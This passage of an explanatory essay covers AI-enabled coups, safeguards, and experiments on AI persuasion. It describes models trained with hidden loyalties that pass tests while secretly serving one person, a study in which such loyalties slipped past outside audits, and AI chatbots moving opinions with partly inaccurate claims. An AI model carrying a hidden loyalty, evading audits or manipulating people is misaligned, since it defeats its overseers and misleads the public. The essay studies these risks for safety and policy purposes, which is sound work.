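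The slow pace that makes the drift hard to notice also gives people time to respond. A wage collapse spread over 20 years would span five American presidential elections, and voters who had lost their jobs could be angry about that without noticing the wider drift. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. They expect limits on AI to be stopgaps, because every limit costs money and gives firms and countries a reason to evade it. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

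People could probably still reverse their loss of income and political power as long as governments need them to staff the police and the army. A government that had automated both could refuse to give power back even if nearly everyone demanded it.

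## How a small group could seize power with AI labour

Automated police and soldiers could also help someone take power in the first place, which has always required a lot of willing helpers.

### Why rulers need so many people

Soldiers, police officers and clerks limit what a ruler can do, because they can refuse orders or quietly obstruct them. A ruler can punish those who refuse, but only with the help of other people, who can refuse too.

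A coup is also much easier to hide when it takes fewer people. Suppose each person who knows about the plan has a 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 0.6% with a hundred plotters and about 60% with ten. These figures are only illustrative, because real plotters influence each other and choose whom to trust.

A coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed because too many people refused to carry it out. On 19 August a committee of eight senior Soviet officials announced that President Mikhail Gorbachev was ill and that they were taking over, when they were actually holding him at his holiday home in Crimea. The committee included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, who together commanded nearly all the country's armed forces. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, climbed onto a tank outside the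 Russian parliament and called the takeover illegal. State television showed this on the evening news. Tens of thousands of people gathered to protect the building, and some tank crews changed sides.

The committee planned to storm the parliament early on 21 August. Officers of Alpha, the KGB's anti-terrorist unit, expected a massacre and wouldn't go in. Several army commanders also held back, though accounts differ on who refused first. The defence minister withdrew the troops later that day, after three protesters had died, and the coup collapsed.

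One person's refusal does little to stop a ruler who can find enough others to obey. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him, and the army killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more.

### Three ways to do without them

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this check, even in established democracies. They assume that AI will be able to do the jobs of the people a coup needs. A small group would then need AIs that served it rather than the law, and the paper describes three ways to get them.

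A head of government or a general could replace staff with AI workers loyal to one person. The leader would need the authority to make the change and AIs that would follow illegal orders. Human-level AI would be enough to replace censors, intelligence analysts and most officials. Replacing soldiers and riot police would also take large numbers of armed robots or drones good enough to control a city.

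Someone who controls an AI's training could give it a hidden loyalty, so that it behaves normally in tests but secretly serves that person. This would work only if the tests missed the loyalty and a government or army gave the AI important work. Every copy of the model would share the loyalty, and AIs that help build their successors could pass it on. A model of human-level ability could carry a hidden loyalty and sabotage an office or a computer network, but it could take over a country by force only if it also controlled weapons.

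Finally, a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons. Davidson and colleagues are describing AI with superhuman abilities. If AI stays at human level, this is the least convincing of the three routes, because exclusive access would amount to having a very large staff, and a rival could rent a similar one unless chips were scarce.

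All three are deliberate acts by particular people, unlike the gradual loss of leverage that comes from automating jobs.

### August 1991 with machines

If the Moscow committee had used AI workers instead of its clerks and technicians, it could have kept Yeltsin off the evening news and cut the parliament's telephone lines. Fewer people would then have known that the parliament needed defending. Human-level AI would be enough for this work. But to enter the building without the Alpha commandos, the committee would have needed armed robots that could get past barricades and fight indoors. No army is known to have these in useful numbers today.

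If such robots had existed, the result would have depended on what they treated as a lawful order. The committee claimed that President Gorbachev was ill and that the vice-president was standing in for him, but Yeltsin had issued a decree calling this a coup. Officers had to decide whom to believe, and many waited to see what others would do. A robot that always obeyed the defence minister would have attacked, while one that followed the constitution would have had to use whatever information the plotters let it have to work out that Gorbachev wasn't ill.

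Copies of one model would also tend to reach the same decision. During the 1991 Soviet coup attempt, some units wavered while others obeyed, which gave the opposition time. In an army that ran on one model, the machines might all refuse, and the coup would fail at once, or they might all obey. Training the model to reject such orders would therefore be an unusually strong safeguard, which would give plotters an unusually strong reason to tamper with that training.

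### Who might try it

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists the groups he most worries could seize power with AI. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Next come democracies that lead in AI. They have safeguards against turning the army and intelligence services on their own people, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around these safeguards. Then come undemocratic countries with large data centres, because their governments could seize the centres.

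Amodei lists AI companies last and finds it "somewhat awkward" to include them. But they control data centres and expertise, and they could use their products to influence very large numbers of users. However, they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would have to do to seize power would be illegal or very suspicious.

Amodei's main fear about AI in the armed forces is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He is writing about AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs in millions of copies. Human-level AI, given enough chips, seems sufficient for the mass surveillance he describes, but probably not for an unbeatable drone army.

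He also has a commercial interest in ranking AI companies last and in his first recommendation, to stop selling chips to China, which would hold back his company's Chinese competitors. But others also think governments are the greater danger. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8%. These are largely gut estimates, and the risk from human-level AI is presumably lower.

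### What stands in the way

A company that plotted a coup would have to get past its own government, which can send police to a data centre or cut off its electricity. The US government has shown that it can act quickly. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, by the political scientist Gunitsky (2026), reports that in June 2026 the government barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and that Anthropic shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June. But a president who can do that to a company can also pressure it to help him. Physical control of data centres would also be much less useful if the police and army relied on a model with a hidden loyalty.

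Competition between developers helps against a plot inside one company, because its rivals have similar models and a strong motive to expose it. It does little against a head of government who buys AI from all of them. Competition also protects less if one developer gets far ahead, which Amodei thinks could happen once each generation of AI builds the next.

Armies adopt new equipment slowly, and robots are scarce. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that seizing military power is much harder than many people suggest. But he is writing about rogue AI, and human plotters may start with big advantages. A defence minister, for example, wouldn't have to steal weapons or break into a command system. Still, any coup in the next few years would need human troops.

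Before then, the danger is that a ruler may need fewer people and be able to choose them better. The Moscow committee couldn't find a few hundred men to storm a building, but AI that monitored officers' messages and spending might have helped. Gunitsky describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local officials objected, and in 2019 governments began to withdraw it. So even in an autocracy, officials could resist surveillance while the state still needed them.

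Some governments would like to need far fewer officials. Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace half the country's officials, and the United Arab Emirates announced this year that AI agents would take over more than half of federal government operations within two years. So far these are only announcements.

In an article with the security expert Bruce Schneier, Gunitsky argues that automation would leave rulers dependent on a few engineers. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes overthrew them. An engineer could delay a warning or make a recognition system fail at a critical moment, and the ruler wouldn't understand the system well enough to notice. The Kremlin seems to know how much it needs such people. When IT specialists began leaving Russia in 2022, it gave those who stayed draft deferments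 and subsidised mortgages. Most autocracies will also have to rent their best AI from abroad. The American companies OpenAI and Oracle, for example, will operate the Emirates' largest AI data centre.

This is a good reason to doubt that a dictator could rule with no human help. It is less reassuring for everyone else, because a few engineers are easier to pay and watch than an army, and the engineers might take power themselves. The plotters would also have to trust the AIs. They would struggle to stop a misaligned AI from taking power for itself, because they would have replaced the people who could have kept it in check.

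Defenders could also use AI, to answer drones with drones and to improve their cyberdefences as attacks improve. Amodei replies that this works only if the defenders' AI is about as capable and as numerous as the attackers'. Even then, he points out, several well-matched powers could each repress their own people, who would have no comparable AI. Nuclear weapons might deter an invasion by an AI-powered army, but they would not protect citizens from their own government.

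### Safeguards, and which ones exist

Davidson and colleagues propose rules against using AI to seize power, audits for hidden loyalties, and shared access to the strongest systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers.

The United States had adopted the last of these by late 2026, at least on paper. In June, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that tells agencies to use models from multiple vendors, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Using multiple vendors makes it harder for one tampered model to control everything. The administration also promised never to use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance of Americans, and ordered an updated directive on autonomous weapons.

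Another provision requires companies and other outside parties to get approval before they disable or change an AI system that the armed forces depend on. This protects the armed forces against a supplier with a hidden off switch. But if a supplier discovered that soldiers were using its model in a coup, it would need permission to switch the model off, possibly from the people behind the coup. Accountability runs up the chain of command to the president, and the fact sheet has no rule for what an AI should do if it is given an unlawful order. Amodei suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to help oversee military AI.

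Some developers have written such rules themselves. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells them to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. It compares such a refusal to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But the constitution covers only general-purpose models, so a specialised military version might follow different rules.

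Outside scrutiny of AI developers is mostly voluntary. A June executive order expands the government's contact with developers before they release advanced models (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*), but companies choose whether to take part (San Mateo Daily Journal, *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*).

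On 29 September, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. Board audits have some value because a board can dismiss a chief executive, but the board relies on the company's staff to tell it what is in the models. *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (Basu, 2026) argues that neither Trump nor the industry's leaders can now plausibly deny responsibility if things go wrong, which may make them more careful. Close ties between a president and leading AI companies would also make one of nonplus's two main routes to seizing power easier, though there is no sign that anyone involved is planning a coup.

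Other governments want more than this. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*), but their statement doesn't bind any developer.

Even mandatory tests might miss a hidden loyalty. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that audits of a model from the outside mostly missed a planted loyalty, while checks of the training data caught it. External auditors would therefore need access to a developer's training data, and those who could refuse include the company leaders most able to plant a loyalty.

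## How persuasive AI-written text is in experiments

The persuasion scenario depends on AI-written text changing people's minds, which researchers have tested on tens of thousands of people. In text conversations of about 15 minutes, AI models now change people's stated opinions more than champion debaters do. They can also get people to sign petitions and give away small sums. But most of the change in opinion fades within months, and almost all the evidence comes from paid participants.

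### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation means influencing people by deceiving them or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement. A message can do both, and whether it is manipulative often depends on facts that aren't in the message.

A union that wants a higher minimum wage might cite accurate studies of workers who gained and leave out the workers who lost their jobs. This one-sided argument is ordinary advocacy, because everyone knows which side the union is on and can look for the evidence it left out. The same text becomes manipulative if it comes from a chatbot that presents itself as neutral, because readers will assume that the evidence was chosen fairly.

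Using a false statistic is manipulation if the person using it knows it is false, and otherwise a mistake. This test is hard to apply to a language model, because it is hard to establish what the model knows, but it is easier to apply to the people who deploy it. If a campaign's staff know that their chatbot gets three claims in ten wrong and use it anyway, they can't call the errors honest mistakes.

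Flattery gives people no reason to believe anything. It can be harmless politeness, such as praising someone's question, but praising their generosity just before asking for money exploits their wish to live up to the compliment.

Appeals to fear are harder to judge. If a planned road will raise pollution, it is fair to tell the parent of a child with asthma, even if the sender found that parent in a database. Picking out people who are anxious about crime and exaggerating the danger exploits their anxiety. It helps to ask whether people would object if they learned how the sender had chosen the message.

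Most experiments record only how far opinions moved, so their results can include both honest persuasion and manipulation.

### How researchers measure an effect

In a typical experiment, people rate how much they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign each person to a conversation with an AI that argues for the statement or to a control group, which might chat with an AI about something unrelated. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. If the group that talked to the persuasive AI averages 58 and the control group averages 48, the effect is 10 percentage points. Because assignment is random, the groups differ at the start only by chance, and the control group shows how much the answers would have moved anyway.

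A 10-point effect is an average. Everyone might have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of them by 50 and the rest not at all, so it doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides. Some researchers instead report the share of people who end up supporting a policy, and those figures aren't comparable with average shifts. To see whether an effect lasts, researchers ask the same people again weeks or months later.

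### Messages, conversations and voters

Early experiments tested whether AI-written text could change opinions at all. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that, among 4,829 participants, single messages moved views on policies such as a carbon tax and an assault weapons ban. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories, such as the idea that NASA faked the moon landings, and that the effect lasted at least two months. In 2026 Costello and colleagues found that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

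AI models persuade people more in conversation than with a fixed message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this, covering more than 91,000 conversations in which British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o moved opinions 41% further in conversation than with a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 moved them 52% further. A month later, 36–42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

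Opinions about famous politicians are harder to move. Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that these conversations raised support for the candidate the AI argued for by 2–3 points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect remained after a month. By comparison, a realistic estimate is that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one point.

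The AI was more persuasive when it discussed policies instead of personalities, and it moved a candidate's opponents more than existing supporters. Lin's team ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The effects reached double digits on the ballot measure, probably because voters had thought much less about psychedelics than about Trump. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effects didn't depend on hiding its intent.

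*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared conversations with AI to real campaign material on the question of whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The conversations raised the share of people in favour by 20 percentage points, while a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate making the same case raised it by 13.5 points. The format favours the AI, because a conversation lasts longer than an advert and people have to pay attention to reply. But an earlier study in a similar setting, with an older model, had found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion.

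### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models and their instructions to see what each change added:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Sending the most promising of a dozen or more drafts (open models) | 2.3 |
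| The same method with the leading companies' models | 0.6 |
| Training the model to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not clearly above zero) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in their post-training, the stage in which developers shape how the finished model behaves. That difference changed persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 points expected from a hundredfold increase in compute.

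The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the other person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least twelve drafts and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download a small model and add a second one to choose its replies, so safeguards at the largest AI companies can't prevent people from building persuasive chatbots.

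Imitation worked better in another team's study, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). Training on persuasive examples made a model clearly more persuasive, and a further stage of preference training added nothing. This experiment was much smaller and wasn't preregistered, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result. The best method may depend on the model.

In the 2025 experiments, telling a model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive than any other instruction did, including instructions to tell stories or appeal to moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of these claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between versions of the chatbot.

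Chen and colleagues found that the same instruction made some models more persuasive and others less. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17 to 20 points but lowered GPT-5's from 20 to 11. In the study's conversations, citing sources and numbers was not clearly linked to changes of opinion, but suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, was strongly linked to them. That correlation may not be causal, because a chatbot may suggest action mainly to people who are already changing their minds. But the drop for GPT-5 comes from a randomised comparison, so piling up facts doesn't make every model more persuasive.

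### Does personal data help?

Many people worry that AI will use personal data to find the argument that works on each individual. The best-known evidence comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people took part in ten-minute debates against either GPT-4 or another person, on topics such as school uniforms. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

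Participants who debated GPT-4 with those details had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent's side than participants who debated a human without them. This means GPT-4 was the better persuader 64% of the time when it and the human weren't equally persuasive. Without the details, GPT-4 wasn't clearly better than a person, and having the details didn't help human debaters.

The result is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 26% to 161%, and the advantage wasn't statistically clear on the topics people felt most strongly about. Larger experiments have found a much smaller advantage. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, some models had each person's opinion, their reasons for it and nine demographic and political facts, but no method of personalisation added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025)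 also found that tailored messages weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

One possible explanation is that people reveal what matters to them in ordinary conversation, so an AI can adapt to them without being given personal data. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had little chance to adapt in this way.

### AI against human persuaders

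Until mid-2025, AI seemed to be about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between them. But the individual results varied a lot, and several came from single messages written by GPT-3, which was already an old model.

The human persuaders in such studies often had little reason to try hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, therefore paid theirs for each success. Participants earned money for correct answers on a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. As they took the quiz, a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for an answer, sometimes the wrong one. Participants gave the answer Claude argued for 68% of the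 time and the answer a human argued for 60% of the time.

The questions in this experiment had correct answers, so it measured accuracy as well as stated opinion. People working alone got 70% right. Accuracy fell to 55% when Claude argued for wrong answers and to 62% when humans did. It rose to 82% when Claude argued for the right answers. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, was clearly more persuasive than the humans only when it argued for wrong answers.

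The hardest test of AI persuasion so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers who canvass the public, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The people being persuaded didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

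| Persuader | Average change of opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

During eight hours of coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but no debater did better than the average AI. Among people who opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to people, depending on the group.

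The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters. The AI in these newer experiments used fewer confident words, such as "completely", than people did and was still more persuasive, which counts against Liu and colleagues' earlier suggestion that AI persuades through such words.

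The human persuaders were also at a disadvantage because they couldn't paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply. They were strangers to the people they tried to persuade, and a friend or family doctor might do much better.

### How long the effect lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues asked the same people again five to ten months later. The effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of talking to a person from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. About 14% of the AI's effect remained, less than half the share that remained after one month in the 2025 experiments.

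The campaign in the story starts eight months before the election. A single conversation that early would have lost most of its effect by polling day, so the campaign would have to keep talking to people or wait until the last weeks.

### Persuasion against accuracy

In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the changes that made models more persuasive mostly made them less accurate too. The researchers used an AI fact-checker, which they tested against professionals, to rate 466,769 claims from the experiments, and it rated 81% as accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under other instructions.

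The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive settings would move opinions by about 16 points on average and by 26 among people who started out opposed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

The errors seem to be a side effect of making more claims, probably because a model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of good evidence. When told to invent information, one model made slightly more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. Persuasive models don't have to be inaccurate. Training models to imitate persuasive conversations made them about 5 points more accurate without making them less persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders.

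In the 2026 experiments, people were very bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to whether people thought it had lied (a correlation of 0.05). True and false claims were also about equally persuasive. Someone who only wants to win an argument therefore has little reason to fact-check the persuader's claims.

Errors can also be more common on one political side. Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to stick to facts, but across countries and models, those supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones.

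People follow an AI's advice less often after they notice it arguing for a wrong answer. When quiz participants had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they then followed its advice 60% of the time instead of 73%. There was no such drop for human persuaders. This wariness of the AI protects people on subjects they already know something about, but it can't help much with a policy they are hearing about for the first time.

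### From opinions to actions

Giving an opinion in a survey takes little effort, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured behaviour instead. They had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and by 19.7 in another.

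The chatbot versions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Concentrating on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, although it still raised the signature rate by 16 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised it by 24. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

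One experiment tested only 15 versions and the other only eight, so they could have missed a moderate link between changing opinions and changing behaviour. Still, the results suggest that a campaign would need one chatbot to win over opponents and another to get its supporters to act.

AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. In the last of their 2026 experiments comparing AI with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations by 21 pence per person. A conversation with a canvasser from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased them by less than 7 pence. When people got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

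None of these experiments measured votes. Signing a petition and giving away part of a £1 bonus are real actions, but they take little effort, and voting for the other party is a bigger step for most people.

### What the experiments leave out

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to have a conversation, usually for money. Outside a paid survey, people can delete a campaign's message without reading it. Some evidence suggests that participants were interested as well as paid. In the 2025 experiments, they could stop after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. However, people who sign up for surveys may be unusually willing to chat about politics, and nobody knows how many voters would spend 14 minutes talking to an AI.

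In most of the experiments, one persuader also had the participant's full attention, and no rival campaign, newspaper or friend replied. Salvi and colleagues' debates come closest to real opposition, because participants had to argue the other side themselves. Participants' views tended to shift towards the side they were defending, except when their opponent was GPT-4 and it had their personal details. Persuasion may be much weaker when people have to argue back.

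*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested a chatbot that tried to correct misconceptions about economics. The chatbot was less convincing when people thought it was politically biased. Voters would have good reason to suspect a campaign's own chatbot of bias. But in experiments so far, labelling a message as AI-generated hasn't made it less persuasive.

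Part of the immediate effect could also come from participants telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, but this is unlikely to explain a difference that is still there months later.

### Do the effects grow as models improve?

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between a model's general ability and its success at changing opinions. But persuasiveness seems to be growing slowly. In the 2025 experiments, each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.6 points. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, that comes to about 1.1 points a year. Among the leading companies' own models, size had no reliable effect.

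The best model in the 2025 experiments moved opinions by just under 12 points, and the models in the 2026 experiments against human experts moved them by about 13. The figures aren't strictly comparable, partly because the debaters in 2026 had picked issues on which they expected to be persuasive, but they aren't evidence of a sharp rise in persuasiveness. The experiments didn't test more capable models released since, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

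Reading speed is also a reason to expect the effect of a single conversation to level off. Tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, added about 4 points. To triple it again at the same number of words per claim, the AI would have to write about 5,300 words in a 14-minute conversation, or nearly 380 a minute, which is faster than most people read. Future models could still become more persuasive by choosing better arguments instead of making more of them.

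Repeated conversations might overcome this limit. An AI could talk to the same person every week, remember what had worked and renew the effect before it faded. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions for future research, and the existing experiments can't show whether the effects would add up or people would tire of the arguments. In the quiz, Claude's influence fell by about one percentage point with each question, mostly because people learned to resist it when it was wrong.

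## Whether persuasion at mass scale could cause a catastrophe

Shifting opinions by a few points could contribute to a catastrophe in two ways. A party, government or movement might use cheap persuasion to win over a population, or to mobilise enough of it to take power or attack a minority. Alternatively, without any side winning, machine-written text might flood every forum until people stop trusting evidence of any kind and society can no longer agree on what to do about a pandemic or a war. This second route could happen even if persuasion hardly works, as long as people think it is everywhere, whereas the first requires persuasion that works well.

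### Kokotajlo's persuasion tools

*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) covers both routes and describes six kinds of tool. Analysers test messages on groups of people, as campaigns already do with focus groups. Feeders are the recommendation algorithms and search engines that choose what people see. Chatbots talk to people directly, while coaches tell a user what to say next when talking to a particular person. Drugs might make people more suggestible, though Kokotajlo's evidence was little more than rumour. The sixth tool targets AIs. Someone who steals a copy of an AI could try huge numbers of inputs on it until one makes it change sides.

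Most of these tools already existed in weak form, and Kokotajlo gave several reasons to expect them to improve faster than people's defences. Software can learn from millions of conversations, whereas propagandists used to learn slowly from noisy signals. Persuasion also doesn't require human-level AI, so the tools could become powerful early. But he expected progress to be gradual and defences to improve, so he thought societies would get worse at working out what is true, though not massively. He gave a 5% chance that this problem matters more than AI alignment.

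Kokotajlo worried most about ideologies. A movement could use persuasion tools to recruit outsiders and keep its own members from leaving. Since the biggest movements have the most money and data, he expected a world with fewer, stronger and more unified ideologies. He later accepted that he may have been wrong to emphasise the number of ideologies, because there could be as many as before, each harder to leave. Either way, people would find it harder to compromise just as they faced new dangers. Kokotajlo therefore called persuasion tools an existential risk factor.

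The essay's subtitle is a question about "AI takeover without AGI or agency", where AGI means human-level AI or better. Kokotajlo later called that wording a mistake. In most of the scenarios he describes, people gain power by using AI, or societies reason less well, but no AI takes over. He still thought the phrase could fit a strange case where people use a tool on themselves until they serve aims that nobody would have chosen.

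The essay also quotes Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk. Dai imagines a system that can produce the most convincing arguments for any conclusion, tailored to any audience, and worries that people could then no longer join a discussion without risking their values.

Such a machine would also make arguments less informative. Suppose you think a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and you would expect to hear a convincing argument for it 90% of the time if it were true and 30% if it were false. Hearing one should raise your confidence to 75%. If a machine can produce a convincing argument 90% of the time in both cases, hearing one should leave you at 50%. It would then be sensible to ignore arguments and judge speakers by whether they seem to be on your side, as another writer quoted in the essay suspects most people already do. So a machine built for the first route could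 lead to the second.

Today's models are some way from this, but in the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude moved people about as far towards wrong answers as towards right ones.

### How many votes a campaign could move

A simple formula gives a campaign's effect on a population:

effect = share of people reached × shift in points × share of the shift that lasts

If a campaign reaches 10% of voters, moves them by 4 points and a third of the shift lasts until polling day, the effect is 0.1 × 4 × 1/3, or about 0.13 points. The table repeats this calculation with effects from experiments on AI conversations. It treats a point on an opinion scale as a point of vote share, which probably overstates the campaign's effect.

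| Campaign | Reached | Shift | Share lasting | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential candidate, a month before the vote | 10% | 2.5 | one third | 0.08 |
| Presidential candidate, last days | 10% | 2.5 | all | 0.25 |
| Policy referendum, five to ten months before | 10% | 12.9 | 14% | 0.18 |
| Policy referendum, last days | 10% | 12.9 | all | 1.3 |
| Presidential candidate, a month before, few people reply | 1% | 2.5 | one third | 0.008 |

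Each voter who switches sides changes the gap between the candidates by two votes, so an effect of 0.13 points changes the gap by 0.26 points. That would have reversed the 2020 presidential result in Georgia, where the gap was 0.24 points, but not in Arizona (0.31) or Wisconsin (0.63). To flip Wisconsin, a campaign would have needed chatbot conversations with about 13% of voters in the last few days, or 38% of them a month earlier. The computing would have cost very little, but it would have been difficult to get more than 400,000 people in one state to talk to a chatbot about the election.

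Real campaigns may do worse than the formula predicts. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Its best estimate of the effect of contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate was zero.

Repeated contact could shift voters more. If a chatbot talked to the same voters every week, each conversation moved them by 2.5 points, and the effects added up but faded by two thirds each month, about 76% of any shift would remain a week later. The total would level off at 2.5/(1 − 0.76), or roughly 10 points. If this happened to 10% of voters, the overall result would move by about one point, enough to decide many close elections. But nobody has shown that the effects add up in this way.

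Changing a regime by persuasion alone takes a far larger shift in votes. The Nazi party's share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932, a gain of about 35 points. Even if every voter had a conversation just before voting that was as effective as those in the policy experiments, the shift would be about a third of that. The Depression caused much of the Nazi gain, and a persuasion campaign would probably need a similar crisis to change a regime.

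Mobilising a minority is easier than converting a majority. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth found that nonviolent movements almost always succeeded if at least 3.5% of the population took an active part at their peak. In experiments, a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by up to 20 percentage points. If a tenth of a country had such a conversation, an extra 2% of the population might sign, but far fewer would join a protest if it meant facing riot police.

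### Radio and mass violence

Mass violence doesn't require a majority either, and radio provides the best historical evidence on whether words can cause it.

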